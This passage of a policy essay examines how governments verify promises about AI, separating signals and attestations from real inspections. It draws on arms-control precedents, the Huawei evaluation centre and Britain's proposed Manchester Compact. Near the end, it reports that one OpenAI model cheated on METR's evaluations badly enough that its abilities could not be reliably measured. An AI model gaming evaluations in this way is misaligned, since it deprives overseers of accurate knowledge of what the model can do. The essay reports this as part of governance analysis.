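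The political conditions behind ABACC may be the hardest to reproduce. Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that its founding depended on technical alignment, political and military confidence between the countries, and both governments' willingness to accept strict inspections. Britain and the United States easily meet the first two conditions, but the United States has shown little sign that it would accept strict inspections. China and the United States lack at least the political and military confidence. Brazil and Argentina also had similar programmes and made the same promise, whereas a supplier state and a receiving state want different things from each other, so their inspections could not be symmetrical.

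Verification could be reciprocal even if the two governments check different things. American inspectors could check that weights stay at a site in Britain, while British testers check that American companies deploy the models they submitted for testing. Each government would give up some privacy and get the assurance it most needs, and either could suspend its part of the agreement if the other cheated.

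### Who could do what

In arms control, states have often accepted their rivals' inspectors, so a serious check does not always need an international body. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Americans watched every truck that left a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 verification arrangements it studied in two-country agreements. In agreements between three or more countries, the share was 53 per cent, and bodies created by the treaty or existing outside organisations handled the rest.

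States seem to accept a rival's inspectors when they can send their own in return. What they have good reason to reject is a rival's inspection of itself. AISI cannot verify for Washington that the British government keeps its promises, because AISI belongs to that government. It could be entirely honest and its word would still be an attestation. This suggests the following division of work:

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
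|---|---|---|
| Test a model and record its fingerprint | National institute | It has the staff and, usually, the access |
| Check that a foreign company deploys the tested model | National institute, with the company's consent | It is checking somebody else |
| Prepare a British site for inspection, with complete records | AISI and the NCSC | Only the host can do it |
| Check that weights stay at that site | American inspectors or a joint team | AISI would be judging its own government |
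| Rerun declared work and run tests in sealed hardware | Joint body | It would hold both sides' secrets |
| Decide whether a discrepancy is a breach | Joint commission | Neither side would let the other decide alone |
| Track chips and search for hidden sites | Intelligence agencies and an international body | The search covers many countries, and others must be able to rely on the result |

The last task would create the strongest need for an international body, because Brazil or Japan, for example, would have little reason to accept a joint statement by the United States and China that neither was cheating. Belfield's proposed international agency would give countries an incentive to join, because only those whose rules it had certified could import the most advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and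 colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Under its draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a ban on the largest training runs, and inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those sites. The draft includes a central technical body but also protects each superpower's own efforts to check the other, which fits the historical pattern.

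Current verification methods fall far short of what that limit would require. Satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 such chips, so inspectors would have to find everything between 16 and 10,000 through sales records, informants and chance discoveries. The paper acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not exist either. It would be far more realistic for two allies to begin with a single named site.

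National institutes could estimate *p*, the chance that a single check detects a breach, which the field badly needs. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects with safety institutes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed checks. AISI's staff already attack other people's safeguards. They could spend a few months trying to smuggle a harmless dummy model out of a British data centre while American inspectors tried to catch them. If the inspectors caught 6 attempts out of 20, the best estimate of *p* would be 0.3, though the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.12 and 0.54. At the bottom of that range, nine independent checks would detect a breach only 68 per cent of the time, so the two governments would need more trials or better checks before they relied on the result.

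## When a signal is accepted in place of a check

Most methods for verifying promises about AI are not ready, so governments that want to share a model soon will have to rely mainly on signals and attestations. That can be a sensible risk if they know they are taking it. Substitution is the mistake of treating a signal or attestation as though verification had taken place. American officials would make this mistake if they assumed that, because AISI is looking after their model, somebody must have checked how the British store it. They could instead acknowledge that they haven't checked and decide that they know the British well enough to go ahead.

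Both officials may decide to share the model, but the first will probably share less to begin with and keep asking questions. The second sees no need to ask and will be slower to notice if something goes wrong.

### Why officials stop at the signal

Checks take far more staff time than signals. Britain's centre for examining equipment from the Chinese company Huawei had 38 staff in 2018 and could look at each relevant product only about once every two years. A memorandum between two safety institutes takes a few officials some weeks. An official who insists on an inspection also has to pay for it and defend the delay this year, while the leak it might have prevented could come years later, when someone else has the job.

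Officials also want the partnership to succeed. A minister who has announced a deal will not want to hear that the partner failed an inspection. Britain has a commercial interest as well. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, suggests that the country could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. That may well be right, but a country that sells assurance has a reason to grant it too easily. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate those securities.

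People take "tested by AISI" to mean "found safe", although the AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned against this. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed, AISI judged the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe. "Tested by AISI" can also refer to any of the three tiers of testing described in the paper. Light, automated tests take one to two weeks including the report, and AISI has only low confidence in them. Standard tests add manual work and new methods of attack. The deepest tests use full teams of experts, sometimes with trials on human users, and can take several weeks.

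A developer can truthfully advertise that AISI has tested its model even if the model did badly. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had evaluated 22 models, making 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks, and that every model was vulnerable.

Few people can tell a signal from a check, and those who can are often several steps removed from whoever makes the decision. In the Huawei case, the engineers' findings went to the NCSC, then to an oversight board, then to the National Security Adviser, who was to assure ministers, Parliament and finally the public. If each of four readers in such a chain passes on an important caveat 70 per cent of the time, it reaches the end only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴), even if nobody lies.

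### What the mistake costs

The supplier in the earlier example gains 4 if it shares a model with a reliable partner and loses 10 if the partner lets it leak. After the partner founded a safety body, the supplier's estimate that the partner was reliable rose only to 0.64, and sharing at that point would lose 1.03 on average. Suppose the supplier can now pay 0.5 for an inspection that 95 per cent of reliable partners and 10 per cent of unreliable ones would pass, and that it shares only after a pass. The expected value is

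(0.64 × 0.95 × 4) − (0.36 × 0.10 × 10) − 0.5 ≈ 1.57

so the inspection makes a bad arrangement worthwhile.

A government that accepts a signal in place of a check treats the founding of the safety body as if the partner had admitted foreign inspectors. Its confidence is therefore 0.93 when its evidence supports only 0.64.

| Estimate that the partner is reliable | Share without a check | Check first |
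|---|---|---|
| 0.64, which the evidence supports | −1.03 | +1.57 |
| 0.93, after overreading the signal | +3.08 | +2.99 |

The mistaken government skips the check because it expects to be 0.09 better off without it. It actually loses 1.03 on average when it could have gained 1.57, so the mistake leaves it 2.60 worse off. The government thinks the check has some value, but slightly less than it takes to carry out, and careful officials tend to cut such checks.

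Skipping the check is sometimes right. Compared with sharing straight away, checking avoids 90 per cent of the losses from unreliable partners, gives up 5 per cent of the gains from reliable ones, and costs 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the partner is reliable, the advantage of checking is

9(1 − *p*) − 0.2*p* − 0.5

which is positive as long as *p* is below about 0.92. Below about 0.31 the supplier should refuse without bothering to inspect. If a leak would cost 100 instead of 10, the upper limit rises to about 0.99. For the weights of the most dangerous models, then, even a very good ally may fall in the range where a check pays for itself.

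This calculation assumes that every unreliable partner leaks and no reliable one does, that the supplier loses nothing by refusing, and that the partner takes no offence at the inspection. The 10 per cent pass rate for unreliable partners is the most doubtful number, since nobody has measured such a rate for AI. If more than about 54 per cent of unreliable partners can pass, the supplier does better to refuse than to pay for the inspection. However, the calculation understates the value of inspection by leaving out deterrence, since some partners would behave better if they knew that inspectors were coming.

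### Declarations about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking whether they comply. In 1986 its members agreed to send one another yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories, biodefence research and past weapons programmes.

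Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. It would have required declarations, site visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks had collapsed by the end of the year, but the existing system of voluntary declarations continued. A small office in Geneva now collects the declarations but has no mandate to judge whether they are true. For most of the two decades after the talks collapsed, fewer than half of the members submitted one in any given year.

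The Soviet Union had already shown that a declaration could prove little. It joined the exchange in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The Soviet government could easily list some laboratories without stopping the programme.

Governments did not always believe the forms. The United States has publicly accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, whatever Russia declares. A country without large intelligence services has much less information to check the forms against, so it is more likely to take them at face value. The declarations may also have taken some pressure off diplomats, who could work every year on better forms and higher participation without asking any country to accept inspectors. Members did not set up a working group with verification in its remit until 2022. But American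 objections had ended the talks in 2001, and it is hard to show that members would have returned to verification sooner without the declarations.

The American argument was a warning that a weak inspection can give a cheat a clean record that people trust more than they would trust a form. The 54 per cent limit in the calculation above illustrates the same problem. That is a good reason to reject a poor check, but the United States offered no better one, so members kept only the declarations.

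### The Huawei centre

Britain came closer to real verification with Huawei, whose equipment was in British telephone and internet networks. In November 2010 a centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine Huawei's products for security flaws. It belonged to Huawei, but its engineers needed the same clearance as members of the British intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre's work each year. The head of the government's cyber security agency chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

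The engineers could read Huawei's source code, the version of a program that people write. But network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files built from source code. Even if the source code is perfect, someone who has read it knows little about a network that may be running something else. A safety institute has the same problem if it cannot tell whether the model it tested is the one the developer deployed.

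For several years the HCSEC Oversight Board was reassuring. Its *2016 Annual Report* advised that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". That same year, the centre wrote a report for the government on flaws in how Huawei built its software, and Huawei rejected the findings. The board later offered "only limited assurance", as quoted in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*.

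The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the technical reasons. Huawei had supplied four products so that the centre could test whether the source code produced the binaries in use. The work showed that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and that some of its tools could produce different output from the same input. Until Huawei fixed these faults, the NCSC could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. The centre's work was still useful, since it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators in 2018 alone. But after eight years, it had not established that the two matched, which full assurance required.

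Huawei announced that it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. This large, costly signal was one of two that the board could easily have accepted in place of a check. The board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities", and asked to see the effect on products in British networks.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, and in the audit covered by the 2019 report it found no high- or medium-priority issues. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists the staff's competence and the quality of their technical tests among the things the auditors did not assess, but a hurried reader could easily have taken a clean audit as good news about the equipment.

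By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code, and had promised the same for official versions of all carrier products sold in Britain from that December. The board still saw no overall improvement in software quality. Matching a binary to its source proves only that they are the same program, so its quality could still be poor. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. It insisted that the NCSC alone must make this choice, since a supplier that can influence the sample can keep inspectors away from its worst products.

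In July 2020, the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted after the United States imposed new sanctions on Huawei, which the NCSC feared would make some products too hard to assess. The board's frank reports did not lead to this decision on their own.

Even so, the board's openness counts in favour of public custodians. It publicly lowered its own earlier assurance, and all its members, including Huawei's, agreed to the 2019 report, which had no confidential annex. AISI's report on its own agents' attacks in July 2026 is another case of a British public body admitting something awkward. The Huawei case is weaker evidence than it might be, though, because it is much easier for Britain to criticise a Chinese company than to tell Washington that a British ministry has mishandled an American model.

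### The case for going ahead without a check

Close allies have shared dangerous secrets for decades without formal verification. The American and British signals intelligence agencies have exchanged intercepted communications under an agreement signed in 1946, and since 1958 the two countries have exchanged information on the design of nuclear weapons. Neither arrangement has an inspectorate like the one Brazil and Argentina created. The partners have decades of daily contact, staff who work in each other's offices, and the knowledge that a serious betrayal would end an exchange both depend on. Nobody designed these as checks, but they provide a great deal of evidence about how a partner behaves. An American official who puts Britain's reliability above 0.92 on that evidence may be justified.

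Insisting on formal checks can also do harm. Inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the promise, and asking to inspect a friendly government suggests suspicion. If two governments spend a year negotiating the terms of inspection, AISI may also miss the chance to help fix flaws in that year's models before release. That loss is close to certain, and the leak that the inspection is meant to prevent might never happen.

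Cooperation that begins without verification can also lead to it, even between enemies. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took 16 years to come into force, largely because they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. American negotiators wanted to put a cable in the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Soviet negotiators preferred to measure the tremors from a distance.

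In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to the Nevada test site for an American explosion on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for a Soviet one on 14 September. Weapons designers from the two countries set up instruments side by side. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that drew on both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. Both countries stopped testing within two years, so the protocol was little used. The personal contacts lasted longer, and after the Soviet Union broke up, scientists from the same American and Russian laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material.

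This case is strong enough to defeat any rule that governments should share nothing until they can verify everything. It is weaker for technology where a single leak is enough to do the harm. During the Second World War, the United States admitted British scientists to the atomic bomb project on Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his memoirs that he did not see how he could have avoided this without insisting on control of Britain's security measures, which would have insulted America's main ally. The British government had no wish to betray the Americans, and its good intentions were what they had most reason to trust, but those intentions did not make its vetting any better.

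The 1988 experiment also differs from most joint work on AI because the two sides practised checking a precise commitment they had already made, a limit of 150 kilotons. When AISI and its American counterpart test a model together, they practise judging the model, and neither learns much about how the other would guard it. The closest equivalent to the 1988 experiment would be the trial with a smuggled dummy model.

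Governments could start such work before they have a treaty to verify. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the US government should do if it took direct control of developing the most advanced AI. Among other things, it recommends a dedicated project to build tools for verifying possible future international agreements. A supplier state could follow that advice without running its own laboratory.

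Close allies can therefore reasonably rely on trust when they exchange findings, warnings and access through a developer's interface, since the supplier can stop sharing if the partner breaks that trust. Before sharing model weights, the supplier should at least inspect the partner's storage, even if the partner is a close ally such as Britain.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's latest proposal will test whether governments can distinguish signals from checks. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would have four "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Most are so far statements of purpose, but each could include a promise that somebody could check.

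| Guardrail | A promise that somebody could check | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | The developer can shut down a named model within ten minutes, in a drill it did not expect | No known method shows that a model will always act as intended |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The developer reports an incident within three days of its first appearance in the logs | Someone outside the company needs a right to see the logs |
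| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | The experts received the access they asked for, on the date they asked for it | Nobody has settled who chooses the experts or what they may see |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Safeguards on a named model resist a set of attacks that the developer has not seen | Confidence can rise without any change in safety |

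The second and third guardrails are the most promising, because they concern what companies do rather than how models will behave in future. At present, though, outsiders cannot easily check even simple figures. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That figure is directly relevant to how fast AI is taking over AI research, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for it. The third guardrail is a promise to allow checks, so it verifies nothing until somebody carries one out.

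The fourth guardrail is the most likely to encourage accepting a signal in place of a check. It makes public confidence part of the goal, and a government could win that confidence with a successful summit and a well-known testing body. The guardrail would be better if it dropped the word "confident" and named the safeguards.

A RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care identified four foundations of compliance: capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The Compact has some leadership and the beginnings of requirements. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.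 The announcement of the Compact does not describe an inspectorate or penalties.

Britain could not fully apply the second and third guardrails at home either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British rules, including no legal powers over access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no compulsory incident reporting. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The government nonetheless wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

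That order is defensible because companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and a British law would have limited force over them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also argues that Britain needs both countries on board. But if Britain passed a law on incident reporting first, other governments could see what the promise meant in practice, and the law would require enough sacrifice from British ministers to be a believable signal.

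Bringing in China and the United States will probably make the text vaguer. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese institutions, proposes a global system centred on the United Nations, which the American government is unlikely to welcome. Negotiators who need both signatures will be tempted to keep the broad principles and drop the log inspections. The result could still be useful, because a signatory would find it a little more awkward to hide an incident, and regular meetings might lead to a firmer agreement, as they did for nuclear tests. But the Compact would do harm if governments cited it as evidence that companies were complying.

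Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Many of them have nobody who could repeat AISI's tests, so the offer is valuable to them, but the risk that they will accept a signal from AISI in place of a check is high. A health ministry that receives an AISI report on a model may treat the report as approval to use the model in hospitals, which AISI never gave.

### Making the mistake harder

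The easiest remedy is for an AISI to report both its methods and what it did not examine, such as the developer's security or the version that customers use. When a test fails to produce a usable answer, the tester should say that too. METR did this in June 2026, when it reported that one OpenAI model had cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure the model's abilities, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount.

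Readers skip caveats, so it matters where a caveat appears. The Huawei board put its main reservation in the conclusion, in the words "limited assurance", so anyone who quoted the conclusion had to quote the reservation too. The same reservation in a paragraph on page 40 would have had less effect. Suppose a similarly blunt phrase reduced the chance of overreading from 40 to 20 per cent. In the earlier example, where the mistake costs 2.60, the phrase would be worth 0.52 on average, about as much as the inspection costs.

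A true finding also goes out of date, and an expiry date would help with that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that conclusions about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A safety institute's finding might lapse when the developer changes the weights or the filters, or after 90 days even if nothing changes. Somebody has to notice a change for this to work, and the developer knows first, so the agreement should require the developer to report changes. A hospital that already relies on the model also needs to know what to do on the day the finding lapses, or it will carry on using the model.

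Confidence grades would let a minister compare two assurances without understanding the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they need more private information and must examine the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible and describe the lowest as the best current practice.

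Applying such a scale to governments would be uncomfortable but informative, because nearly every assurance that one state now gives another about AI would get the lowest grade. Officials might also take "level 1" to mean "passed", and so again accept a signal in place of a check. Grades are also of little use if the people who award them benefit from high ones, as the rating agencies showed.

That makes it important to separate the office that vouches from the office that negotiates. Under Burnham's plans, AISI is to draft standards for a British diplomatic initiative, test models for other countries and advise the prime minister, who wants the initiative to succeed. Even honest staff may find it hard to tell a partner, in the week of a summit, that British storage has failed a security review.

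Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a related problem in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic and meant to keep both roles. Onwurah asked the government whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. For attestations to foreign governments, the answer should probably be yes, because the conflict would affect every important decision.

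Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for auditors that would also suit a safety institute, including published financial interests, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a separate body that audits the auditors. Britain could add a rule that negotiators may request an attestation but may not see or edit the draft. The negotiators would still need technical advice, so AISI could lend them specialists who take no part in writing attestations during the talks. This would be expensive for an institute that already struggles to match private salaries, and a prime minister could still pressure its directors in private, but the directors would at least have a rule to cite when they refused.
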